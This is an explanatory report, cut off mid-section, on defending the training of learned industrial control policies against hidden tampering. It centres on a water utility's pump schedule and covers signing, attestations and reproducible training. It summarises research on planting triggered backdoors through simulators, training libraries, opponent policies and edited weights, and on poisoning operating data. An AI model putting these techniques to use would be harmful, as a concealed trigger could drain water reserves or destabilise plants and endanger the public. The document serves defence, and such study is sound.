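# Protecting the training of industrial control policies against hidden tampering

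## How a learned control policy is made and where it can be corrupted

Industrial control is the automatic steering of physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, cooling units and transformers, to keep a process within the bounds its operators want. Engineers have traditionally written the control rules by hand, but some plants and utilities are beginning to use rules that a machine-learning program worked out from a simulation of the plant, records of its past operation, or both. Such a learned rule is called a policy. It consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can read it the way an engineer reads control code. Anyone who tampers with the simulation, the records or the training can therefore hide a response in the policy that ordinary tests do not reveal and that the tamperer can trigger later.

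Four safeguards against hidden tampering apply during training: signing and versioning the simulators and data, making training runs repeatable, having a second organisation retrain the policy, and comparing policies that different teams trained separately. How well each one works depends on how the policy is made and where someone can interfere with that process.

### The control loop and the policy

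A control loop repeats a few steps for as long as the plant runs. Sensors measure the process, a controller turns the measurements into an action, the equipment carries the action out, and the sensors measure the result. In a waterworks, the controller is typically a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer wired to the pumps. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings, displays them to operators and logs them. The logged measurements and actions are the plant's operating data.

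The policy in this loop is a function π that takes what the sensors report of the plant's state and returns an action. A hand-written policy can be as short as "start pump 2 when the tank drops below four metres". A learned one is usually a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers called weights.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way of finding those weights. The training program tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and shifts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Formally it looks for the policy with the highest expected total

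J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the only statement of purpose that enters training. If it leaves something out, the policy has no reason to take account of it.

Trial and error on a town's water supply is unacceptable, so most of it takes place in a simulator, which is software that imitates the plant and returns its next state after each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) used EPANET, a standard hydraulic simulator, with models of two test networks. A simulator can also be a learned model. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes one for a real utility with six pump and valve stations and 18 demand zones. The training data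 were the utility's records from 2019 to 2023, at 15-minute intervals, and the policy produced recommendations for the next 24 hours.

### A pump schedule for a regional water utility

Suppose a regional water utility buys a pump-scheduling policy from a software vendor. The utility and vendor are invented, but the plant is closely modelled on a real one. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) describes the real plant and provides a simulator and three years of data recorded at one-minute intervals. Four fixed-speed pumps of different sizes lift treated water into two tanks on higher ground. The tanks behave as a single tank that is ten metres deep and holds 16,000 cubic metres. Normally at most one pump runs at a time.

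Every minute the policy receives the tank level, the current water consumption, the time of day, the month, the previous action and how long each pump has run that day. It also receives a yes-or-no flag for whether the tank has dropped below six metres since midnight, because water that never turns over goes stale. The policy then chooses one of five actions, which are to run one of the four pumps or to run none. The reward is higher when the pumps use little electricity for the water they move. It falls sharply when the tank is full or when the level drops below three metres, the reserve that operators keep for emergencies. Frequent switching, which wears out the pumps, also lowers the reward, as does keeping the level too high for the water to turn over.

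The vendor first builds a simulator by entering the utility's pipes, pumps and tanks into a third-party hydraulic engine. It then compares the simulator's output with two years of the real plant's operating data, which the utility exports as about a million rows at one-minute steps. During training, the simulator replays water consumption from the same records, because consumption depends on the town, which it doesn't model. The policy also learns from the human operators' logged decisions before it improves on them.

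Next the vendor writes the reward as code, picks a training library and chooses the settings. The complete specification of a run is called its recipe, and it consists of the code, data, simulator version, settings and random seed (the number from which the computer derives its random choices). The run simulates one day after another, each 1,440 steps long, and adjusts the weights as it goes. It produces a file of weights, which the vendor tests on days held back from training, packages and sends to the utility. The utility's engineers install it on a server that reads from SCADA and passes pump commands to the controllers.

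Every file that enters or leaves this process is an artifact, and many artifacts come from outsiders. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) mapped the process using a framework from software supply-chain security. Developers take code or trained policies from public repositories, add libraries and other components, assemble them, run the training, package the result and deploy it. They seldom alter or inspect what they download, because small changes to training code can ruin performance.

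### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a planted response that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, occurs in the policy's inputs. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) defines the attack as a policy that performs nearly as well as the best one under normal conditions, paired with a trigger that makes that policy perform badly. At the water utility, the backdoored policy might schedule pumps sensibly for years and then, on one odd combination of readings, keep every pump off while the tank drains. The attacker needs a way to produce that combination, such as falsifying a reading.

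Testing is very unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If just five of the policy's inputs could each take a hundred distinguishable values, there would be ten billion combinations, and a year of one-minute test steps would cover only about half a million. The attacker also picks a combination that normal operation does not produce.

Corrupt training can do harm without any trigger. Bad data may produce a policy that wastes electricity or lets the tank level swing. This damage at least has a chance of showing up in acceptance tests, if the tests resemble the real plant closely enough. Much of the research on falsified operating data concerns this kind of harm and covers backdoors less than its titles might suggest.

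### Six corruption cases

An attacker can get at the utility's policy in six ways, and each safeguard has to face all of them.

1. Someone swaps or edits the finished policy. An intruder replaces the weights file after the vendor's last test and before the utility installs it.
2. Someone alters a stored dataset or simulator. The utility's two years of records lie in a shared folder for a month, and somebody changes them there.
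3. The trainer departs from the agreed recipe. The vendor, or a single engineer working for it, slips in extra data or different reward code and reports the run as agreed.
4. The simulator is malicious as released. The developer of the hydraulic engine built the tampering in, so the vendor has an exact copy of a bad original.
5. The operating data are false before anyone records them. A tampered level sensor sends wrong values, and the log stores them correctly.
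6. A shared component is corrupt. A training library or a third-party policy that the vendor downloaded brings the tampering with it, to this vendor and to every other user.

Comparing a swapped policy or an altered dataset with the original would expose the change. This check is impossible for a simulator that was malicious from its first release, or for readings that were already false when they left the sensor, because no untampered version of either ever existed.

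### Experiments on simulators, components and finished policies

Case 3, the dishonest trainer, has the longest experimental record. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) points out that early backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning assumed the attacker could change the victim's training at will, and that some in effect had the user hand over the whole training job. There is little doubt that such a trainer can plant a backdoor, and researchers have recently studied how little access an attacker needs to do so.

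In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker who controls only the simulator can plant a hidden trigger in a policy. Their attacker could neither change nor observe the reward, and did not know what task the victim would train for. They tested the attack on three standard simulated control tasks, two with running or hopping figures and one with a reaching arm. The trigger was present in 1% of training steps, and the simulator interfered in a further 0.2 to 2%, depending on the task. After training, the policies took the attacker's chosen action, within a set tolerance, in 92.4%, 94.1% and 98.5% of triggered situations. Without the trigger, they did 6% worse than clean policies in one task and slightly better in the other two, differences roughly within the variation between training runs. With a different training algorithm, the attack's success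 rates rose to between 99.5% and 100%.

Rathbun and colleagues back these figures with a proof. Under a mild assumption about the task, the best possible policy in the corrupted simulator is also the best possible policy for the original task, and it always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. A more capable training algorithm therefore offers no protection, because it finds the backdoored policy more reliably. Watching the simulator's behaviour may not help much either, because developers often vary simulators at random to make policies sturdier, and an attacker can pass the tampering off as part of that variation. As an immediate precaution, the researchers suggest using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code someone can read, though they do not regard code review as infallible.

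They also moved two policies onto real robots. One drove a small wheeled robot across an intersection, and the other had a larger robot carry a ball on a plate to a table. When the researchers hung a piece of foam in view as the trigger, the first robot drove into another vehicle and the second veered off and dropped its ball. They knew of no earlier reinforcement-learning backdoor that had caused harmful behaviour in real hardware. These tests were demonstrations, documented with videos and recorded speeds but no physical success rate, and the rooms closely matched their simulated versions.

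Vyas and colleagues covered two other points of entry, using six Atari video games. In one attack they corrupted a component of the training library, the buffer that holds recent experience until the program learns from it (case 6). The resulting policies took the attacker's action in 97 to 100% of triggered situations in three games, but in only 23 to 31% in the other three. Even a low rate could do serious damage. In Space Invaders, where the rate was 23%, the score fell by 78% when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the policies performed at 76 to 100% of a clean policy's level, so in some games a buyer with a good benchmark might have noticed a problem. It follows from the attack's design that retraining with the same corrupted component does not remove the backdoor, which matters for any safeguard that relies on retraining.

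Their other attack edited the weights of a finished policy (case 1). It needed no training data and only minutes of computing, and it worked in 99 to 100% of triggered situations in all six games. The edited policies' normal performance was at least 85% of a clean policy's. Vyas and colleagues applied two published methods for finding and removing backdoors. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the methods restored a policy with an older kind of backdoor to scores of 20 or more, but the policy with edited weights stayed near −20. This looks like the easiest of the six cases for an attacker who can reach the file, and it requires no knowledge of how the vendor trained the policy.

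A third-party policy can also be the corrupt component. Developers often download policies for their own policy to practise against. Liu and colleagues let the attacker control only such a practice opponent, restricted it to legal moves, and limited the attack to 3% of the training data. Across three games, two training algorithms and two network types, the trigger worked between 31% and 91% of the time, and networks with a memory for earlier steps were more vulnerable. In the worst cases, the victim's score dropped by more than 80% when the opponent spent 30% of its time on the trigger. When the opponent spent 10% of its time on it, the losses were smaller, at 18% in one of those cases and half in another. Extra training against honest opponents helped only a little, lowering the success rate in one game from 83% to 70%. In Pong, with the simpler network, the attack was visible in the victim's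 ordinary score, which fell from 18.9 to 15.3.

This result applies only partly to the water utility because a pump schedule has no opponent. It would apply if the vendor used a policy from elsewhere to simulate a neighbouring system, such as the treatment works upstream, and trained the pump policy against it. Liu and colleagues found that the attack also works between partners who are supposed to cooperate, which is closer to the utility's situation.

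### Experiments on operating data

Research on false data comes mostly from control theory and deals with simpler controllers, which a designer computes directly from a plant's records. The attacks studied there ruin the controller outright, without a trigger. The results are still relevant to case 2 (altered storage) and case 5 (falsified readings), because they show how little the data reveal about whether someone has tampered with them.

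*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves a general limit on detecting tampering from the dataset alone. If at least one sensor's records are in unprotected storage, an honest dataset from one plant can be identical to a doctored dataset from a slightly different plant. A detector that receives only the dataset must classify both the same way, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm. Knowing that the attacker tampered with only a few sensors does not help, but information from outside the dataset does, such as records in protected storage or a trusted model of how the sensors relate to the plant.

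*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who alters measurements during recording, transmission or storage, without a model of the plant or knowledge of how the designer will compute the controller. It proves that this attacker can still make every linear controller that looks stable on the false data unstable on the real plant. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a concealed attack, which falsifies sensor readings only during data collection and leaves the defender's anomaly score unchanged. In simulation, the resulting controller had a spectral radius of 2.67, which is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows at each step. Any value above 1 means the system is unstable. However, this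 attacker needs full knowledge of the plant, the design method and the detector, which presupposes a long and thorough infiltration.

Intruders have reached the equipment that produces such readings. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that US agencies have been tracking a group that has broken into controllers at water and energy facilities since at least March 2026, and that the FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays. Such tampering does not necessarily reach a training set, but it easily could, because displays and logs commonly draw on the same controllers.

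### From robots and games to process plants

The experiments are in some respects closer to real plant control than they look. The 2023 water study trained its pump policies with proximal policy optimisation, the same algorithm that Rathbun and colleagues attacked in their main tests. Their simulated control tasks also resemble pump scheduling because the inputs are short lists of measurements rather than the screens of pixels used in games.

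The trigger in those simulated tasks is a weaker parallel to a real plant, because it was an extra input that existed only to signal the trigger, and no plant would have one. An attacker on the water utility would have to compose the trigger from real readings and then make that pattern occur. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes the same criticism of the field, noting that most experiments use Atari-style games or simplified control tasks in which the attacker controls every input, while in a real system the attacker cannot control some of them. At the utility, for example, tank level and consumption come from different instruments, and the time of day comes from a clock.

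Some plants also respond slowly. A robot can crash within a second of one wrong action, but a water tank takes much longer to drain. If the town draws 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a full tank takes about eleven hours to fall to its three-metre reserve with every pump off, so one wrong minute has almost no effect. To cause harm, a backdoor would have to keep the policy misbehaving for hours, in view of the operators and despite any run-time limits. Voltage control and some chemical processes leave far less time, so this protection applies more to water tanks than to industry in general.

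In the experiment closest to real plant operation, Chen, Xie and colleagues (*Mind the Intention*, 2026) planted backdoors in models that forecast solar output and similar quantities for local electricity networks, then fed the forecasts to the software that schedules the equipment. On clean inputs, the forecasts were almost as accurate as those of an untouched model. With the trigger present, the share of voltages outside the permitted range in the voltage-control task rose from 0.12% to 0.80%, averaged over four simulated networks, and two anomaly detectors did no better than chance. In a worked example, the false forecast left batteries undercharged for the evening and cut off electric-vehicle charging, while the transformer and capacitor settings did not change. Chen and colleagues call backdoor attacks "largely unexplored" in power system operation. There seems to be no comparable experiment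 on a learned policy that itself runs a pump station or a substation.

No backdoored control policy appears to have been found in an operating plant, although attacks on plants are common. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counts 57 publicly recorded cyber incidents with physical effects in heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a January 2026 attack on a water utility in which AI was the intruder's tool rather than the target. The intruder had Anthropic's model Claude survey the utility's office network, where it identified a server connected to the plant's control systems. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that policies are safe. Few plants run learned controllers, so attackers have few targets, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no incident to report.

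## Signing and versioning simulators, datasets and policies

The water utility cannot easily compare its policy with the vendor's original, because a second copy could arrive by the same compromised route as the first. A digital signature lets the utility check the file against a short record that only the vendor could have produced. Versioning keeps every state of a simulator or dataset under its own permanent identifier, so that a signature refers to one exact file and not to "the March export" or "the current build".

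### Integrity, authenticity and provenance

A file has integrity if nobody has changed it since a known moment, and authenticity if it comes from the party whose name is on it. Its provenance is the history of the inputs, process and people that produced it. The utility may know that its weights file is the vendor's own unaltered work without knowing what data the vendor trained it on.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts signed claims about a model into three kinds. CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM and other companies. An integrity claim identifies the file, a provenance claim describes how someone made it, and a property claim attributes some quality to it. For the pump-scheduling policy, the vendor could sign the following:

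- This is the weights file we released (integrity).
- We trained it in this simulator, on your records from the past two years, with this reward code (provenance).
- It kept the tank above three metres on every test day (property).

In CoSAI's scheme, each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". This ending provides authenticity because the signature ties the claim to a named party.

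A utility that receives a signed claim decides whether it trusts the signer, checks that the signature is valid, and then believes the claim. If the claim later proves false, the utility trusts the signer less. None of these steps tests whether the claim is true. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness, which depend on the training and the data. A vendor can still sign a false claim about its training data, although it cannot later deny having made the claim.

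### From a hash to a public log

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single tank reading in a million rows gives a completely different hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes two properties that make hashes useful for security. First, nobody can practically construct a file that produces a given hash, so an intruder cannot make a malicious policy whose hash matches the honest one's. Second, nobody can practically find any two files that share a hash. This protects the utility from the vendor, which could otherwise prepare a harmless and a harmful policy with the same hash, submit the harmless one for testing and deliver the other.

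A hash is of little use if the utility downloads it from the same server as the policy, because an intruder who replaces the policy can replace the hash too. A signature solves this with a pair of keys. The vendor keeps a private key k secret and publishes a matching public key K. It then computes

s = Sign(k, H(m)),

and anyone can run Verify(K, H(m), s), which succeeds only if the signer used k and the file has not changed. Without k, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement.

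A policy usually consists of several files, so the vendor signs a manifest that lists every file with its hash. CoSAI recommends this over signing each file separately, partly because separately signed files can get out of sync. The pump policy's package, for example, would include the constants that convert a tank level in metres into the number the network takes as input. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine this month's weights with last year's constants, and the policy could misread the tank level even though every signature was valid. The combination would fail a manifest check because no signed manifest would list both files.

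Signatures can be trusted only while the private key stays secret, since anyone who steals it can sign whatever they like. One remedy is to use short-lived certificates. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the signer logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate for signing, so there is no long-lived key to steal. An attacker could still steal the account or insert malicious code into a product before its maker signs it. In the SolarWinds attack, which CoSAI cites, customers installed malicious updates that had the company's valid signature.

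Attestations extend signing from files to the steps that produce them. After each step, whoever carried it out signs an attestation containing the hashes of the inputs and the output. It also includes the hash of each input's attestation, which links the attestations into a chain. The utility can follow this chain from the finished weights back to its own data export. If someone alters an earlier attestation, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next.

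The last component is an append-only public log of signatures and attestations. It typically uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash is left. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one. Anyone who saved an earlier root can also check that the operator has only added entries since then. If a vendor signed two different files as "release 3.1", one for the auditor and one for the utility, both would be in the public log. A thief who signed a file with a stolen key would also leave an entry there, provided that the utility accepts only logged signatures. The entries are hashes, so the utility would not have to publish a map of its pipes.

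### Signing the pump schedule

The utility and vendor have to pin (record the exact hash of) everything that can change the policy. They could divide the work for the pump schedule as follows.

| Step | What the hash covers | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | Two years of one-minute records | The utility, before the file goes into any shared folder |
| Simulator engine | The compiled build and its source code | The engine's developer |
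| Plant model | Pipe network, pump curves, tank dimensions and solver settings | The vendor, then the utility after checking it against its own drawings |
| Recipe | Reward code, training settings, libraries, random seed and the hashes of all the items above | The vendor and the utility, before the run starts |
| Training run | All inputs and the resulting weights | The engineer in charge or, better, the training machine itself |
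| Acceptance test | The weights tested, the test days and the scores | A tester from outside the training team |
| Release | Weights, scaling constants and surrounding software | The vendor |

Some of these entries are easy to overlook. Solver settings include the time step and the tolerance at which the hydraulic engine stops refining its answer, and changing either one gives slightly different tank levels. Libraries need a hash because someone who controls the repository can put a different file under the same version number. The seed has no security value of its own, but it is needed to replay the run exactly.

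Before loading the policy, the plant server recomputes the hashes of the files on its own disk, compares them with the manifest and rejects the package if any file is missing or extra. It checks that each signature comes from a party the utility accepts for that step, then follows the attestations back to the recipe that both sides signed. The most valuable comparison is between the data hash in the training attestation and the one the utility computed on the day of export, because the utility does not have to trust anyone else for the second hash.

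CoSAI advises producers to sign models as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. Gan and Ghodsi mention a real insider attack, by an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. Users should verify the signature as close to use as possible, ideally just before the file loads into memory. At the utility, that would mean a check at every server restart, with a hand-written schedule ready in case the check fails.

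A valid signature should not count if it comes from the wrong party. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) built a program that decides whether a model may go into service and tried nine manipulations on it. When the program only checked that the required signed records existed, it stopped three. For example, it accepted a robustness result signed by the model's own developers and a certificate issued for a different deployment. When it also checked who was allowed to sign each record, and for which version and deployment, it stopped eight. The stricter check took less than half a millisecond for nine records, so speed is no reason to choose the weaker one. At the utility, the weaker check would let the vendor certify its own acceptance test or attach results from another town's pumps.

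### Existing systems

Companies already use the simplest form of signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body for the security of open-source software. The format puts a manifest and a signature in a separate file, so the signer does not have to change the model. It works with Sigstore, a company's own certificates or a plain key pair, and the last two would suit a control network with no internet connection. People from Google, NVIDIA, Intel, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Red Hat worked on the format.

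NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs each model just before publication, so the signature protects the model on its way to the customer but does not cover its training. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's identity, and recorded the signature in Sigstore's public log. Most users would not notice this process, which is a strong advantage, but it also begins after training has ended.

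*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype from Intel Labs, records the training itself. It runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and even from the machine's operator. The processor measures the software that starts there. Atlas hashes every input and output, and when training ends it signs the record with a key generated inside the protected area and adds the record to an append-only log. Before a later step uses the result, a verifier checks the signatures and hashes, confirms that the expected software ran, and traces the chain back as far as its policy requires.

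Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while adapting two existing language models, BERT (a widely used text model) and a model that ranks search results by relevance. Training took less than 8% longer, and most of the extra time went to generating manifests. They call these measurements preliminary and note that hardware support for attesting what happens on graphics processors is still incomplete. This gap may matter less for a pump policy, which is small enough to train on ordinary processors.

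The bigger difficulty for the utility is that the vendor may own the machine. Atlas does not defend against physical attacks on the hardware or against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing or power use. A vendor that trains on its own servers has full physical access to them. The attestation would be more convincing if the training ran at a cloud provider with no stake in the contract, although the utility would then have to trust that provider's physical security.

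Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, speeds up checking. An ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and this delay tempts users to skip the check. Sentry hashes models on the graphics processor as they load, and its fastest method was 11 to 269 times faster than the conventional one. The utility doesn't need this speedup, because an ordinary computer can hash a pump policy and a million rows of records in about a second.

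Sentry's treatment of datasets is more relevant. It uses a type of hash that adds up, so that for two sets of records with nothing in common

H(S₁ ∪ S₂) = H(S₁) + H(S₂).

Several parties can sign their own parts of a dataset, and the trainer can verify each part even after shuffling them together. If a utility's records come from several pumping stations, each station could sign its own, and the trainer could then tell which station's records had been altered after signing. Sentry assumes that signers are honest, so it covers only what happens to an artifact after it is signed.

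None of these projects reports a trial on a plant simulator or a control policy. Gan and Ghodsi tested image and text models, and NVIDIA and Kaggle sign whatever models they host. The gap is probably due more to a lack of attention than to a lack of technology. Maruseac and colleagues' format can already include datasets, and it could probably cover simulators, which are also collections of files.

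### Incomplete manifests

A manifest protects only what it lists. In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's experiment, the only manipulation that passed every check changed something that nobody had listed as an input. They then measured how common such omissions are, using the histories of 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC). This open-source tool records which files each stage of a machine-learning pipeline depends on, and reruns a stage only when a listed file or setting changes.

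DVC reused an old result after 3.3% of 38,083 saved changes, even though the code or configuration behind that result had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. More than half of the stages that ran a Python program did not list all the project code that the program used. Counting changes to the installed libraries raises the 3.3% to 13.2%. Most of the changes that DVC missed were harmless. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked a sample of 40 cases by hand and found 14 in which the change plausibly altered the result.

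One of the projects produces initial property valuations for Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers changed a line in the script that measures how fair the valuations are. They had not listed the script as a dependency, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures, and those figures would have passed a check of signed records. The maintainers listed the scripts as dependencies in August 2024, and the problem did not recur in the next 141 changes.

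Nobody in these projects was trying to deceive anyone, but an attacker at the pump vendor could exploit the same weakness by leaving a file of reward settings off the manifest and changing it later. Every signature would still be valid. The best defence is to have software generate the list. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla automatically added all the code that each program imports, the share of changes with outdated results fell from 3.3% to 0.4%. They also recommend pinning the whole software environment by its hash. They point out that public repositories are not a sample of industrial practice. A vendor under contract may keep better lists, but it would be unwise to assume so without checking.

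### Valid signatures on bad originals

A valid signature does not show that a simulator or dataset is free of tampering. Rathbun and colleagues showed that altering a simulator's mechanics is enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose the developer of the hydraulic engine built such a change into version 4.2 and then signed it. The utility's checks would all succeed. The engine's hash would match, the developer's signature would be genuine, and every later attestation would correctly name version 4.2. Even the claim about test results would be true, because the policy behaves well until the trigger appears. The checks would also succeed if a tampered level sensor sent false values and the utility signed them on the day of export. A manager who takes "signed" to mean "safe" would be worse off than one who had no signatures and stayed suspicious.

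Someone could read the simulator's code, and AI has made this far easier. Of a batch of 1,752 serious flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview reported in open-source software, 90.6% proved genuine. Outside security firms assessed most of the batch. Repairing flaws is slower than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them.

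These are mostly accidental security holes, whereas a malicious simulator runs without faults and returns wrong numbers. Two other projects come closer to that problem. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent work out general rules that a piece of code should obey, then search for inputs that break them. The agent found errors in NumPy and SciPy, numerical libraries that many Python simulations depend on. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that violate their own implicit rules, which rarely causes the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using AI to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

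Sabotage can be harder to find than an honest mistake because a saboteur can put it where odd code looks normal. Hydraulic engines contain many empirical correction factors and special cases for awkward flow conditions, so one more that is active only in a narrow range would not stand out. Nobody seems to have planted such changes in a real simulator and published how many an AI reviewer finds. Inspection is worth the modest effort, but its detection rate is unknown. It also requires access to the source code and proof that the vendor's compiled build came from that source. A signed provenance claim can provide that proof if the utility trusts whoever compiled the build.

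Formal verification replaces searching with mathematical proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This took a few weeks, whereas verification has historically needed years of expert effort. The utility would not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small, verified program checks each step and rejects the proof if it is invalid (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). In this respect a proof is better than a signed property claim, which is only as trustworthy as its signer.

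A proof guarantees only the properties it states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the compiled test programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. A malicious simulator could satisfy all of these conditions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is now specifying what the software should do. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, likewise explains that in TLA+, a language for describing system designs, there is nothing to verify without a property.

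For the water tank, a useful property is easy to write down. Water is conserved, so in every simulated step

A · (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) = (Q_in − Q_out) · Δt,

where h is the tank level, A the tank's surface area of 1,600 square metres, Q_in and Q_out the flows in and out, and Δt the length of the step. A proof that the engine always obeys this equation would rule out any tampering that moves the level without moving water. It would not rule out an engine that exaggerates a pump's flow or its electricity use when the trigger is present. Closing that gap requires a complete specification, in which the next state follows from listed physical quantities through listed equations and from nothing else. Someone other than the engine's developer would have to write it. This looks feasible for a tank and four pumps and much harder for a chemical plant, where engineers themselves disagree about the right equations.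 There seems to be no published proof of this kind for any simulator used to train a control policy.

Neither approach can establish whether a recorded sensor reading was true, but the conservation equation offers a rough test. If the consumption meter reads 50 cubic metres an hour too high, the tank's actual level will drift from the expected one by about three centimetres an hour, or 75 in a day, which an engineer would notice. An attacker who falsifies the meter and the level sensor consistently would pass this test. Each instrument's controller could sign its readings as it records them, which would at least protect some of the data from later changes. Shinohara and colleagues identified such protected records as one aid to detection.

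Signatures become useful again once someone discovers the tampering. If researchers find a backdoor in version 4.2 of the engine, any utility with complete attestations can search them for that version's hash and find within minutes which policies to withdraw. Without those records, it would have to ask its vendor, who may not remember. The log also prevents the developer from quietly replacing version 4.2 with a clean file and denying that the tampered one existed. CoSAI and OpenSSF both present this kind of tracing as a main benefit of signing.

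Recall works only after someone discovers the bad component, which may never happen. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's figures suggest that many manifests would omit some components, so searching manifests for a bad component would miss some of the policies that contain it. The threat of losing customers may restrain a commercial developer, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the developer's network and signs in the developer's name.

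### Verdict on the six cases

1. **Swapped or edited policy:** Signing stops this, provided that the server checks the package just before loading it and the attacker does not have the key. Vyas and colleagues' attack on finished weights would fail at a simple comparison of hashes. An intruder who fully controls the plant server could switch the check off, but could then also send commands to the pumps without any policy.
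2. **Altered dataset or simulator in storage:** Signing exposes any change made after the signature, so the utility should sign its records before they leave its own systems. Anything that happened to the log before the export remains hidden.
3. **Trainer who departs from the recipe:** An ordinary signature only fixes responsibility, because a dishonest vendor can sign a false account. Training inside protected hardware could expose extra data or different reward code, if both sides agreed on the recipe beforehand and somebody competent read it. Nobody has reported trying this with a control policy.
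4. **Simulator that is malicious as released:** Signing fails here. Inspection may find the tampering, and a proof against a complete specification could exclude it, but neither has a track record with simulators.
5. **Operating data that are false before anyone records them:** Signing fails again and preserves the false values faithfully. Comparing instruments with one another catches careless falsification.
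6. **Corrupt shared component:** The outcome depends on where the corruption happened. If someone replaced a library on a download server, the maintainers' signature exposes the swap. If the maintainers released it corrupt, the signature is valid and the tampering goes through, though a complete manifest would later identify every policy that used the component.

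## Reproducible training as a check on the trainer

A signature commits the pump vendor to its account of the training run, but the account may still be false. The utility could test it by having someone else repeat the training with the same recipe. If the second run produces exactly the same weights, the vendor's policy is what the recipe produces, unaffected by undeclared data or different reward code. Training runs rarely match exactly even when everyone is honest, so both sides have to prepare for the check before training starts.

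### Exact replay and statistical reproduction

Exact replay means repeating a training recipe and obtaining the same weights bit for bit, which is easy to check by comparing file hashes. Statistical reproduction, a looser standard, means running the recipe again, usually with several random seeds, and checking that the new policies perform about as well as the original, although their weights differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "reproducibility" in this second sense, meaning that other people can trace the experiment, its variance is known, and the conclusions do not depend on one hidden seed.

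Statistical reproduction would let the utility check that the promised electricity savings did not come from one lucky run, but it is nearly useless against a backdoor. The policies that Rathbun and colleagues backdoored through the simulator scored about as well as clean ones when the trigger was absent, so they would pass. Comparing actions instead of scores doesn't help much either, because clean policies also differ from one another. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight policies for each of two simple control tasks, changing only the seed. On fresh states, the policies chose the same action 51.4% of the time, about as often as expected by chance, so a tampered policy would be hard to spot among them.

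Exact replay proves only that this training recipe, run on these inputs, produces these weights. It does not show that the inputs are trustworthy or that the recipe is harmless.

### Why identical recipes give different weights

A computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 leaves it there. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In standard 64-bit arithmetic,

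(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

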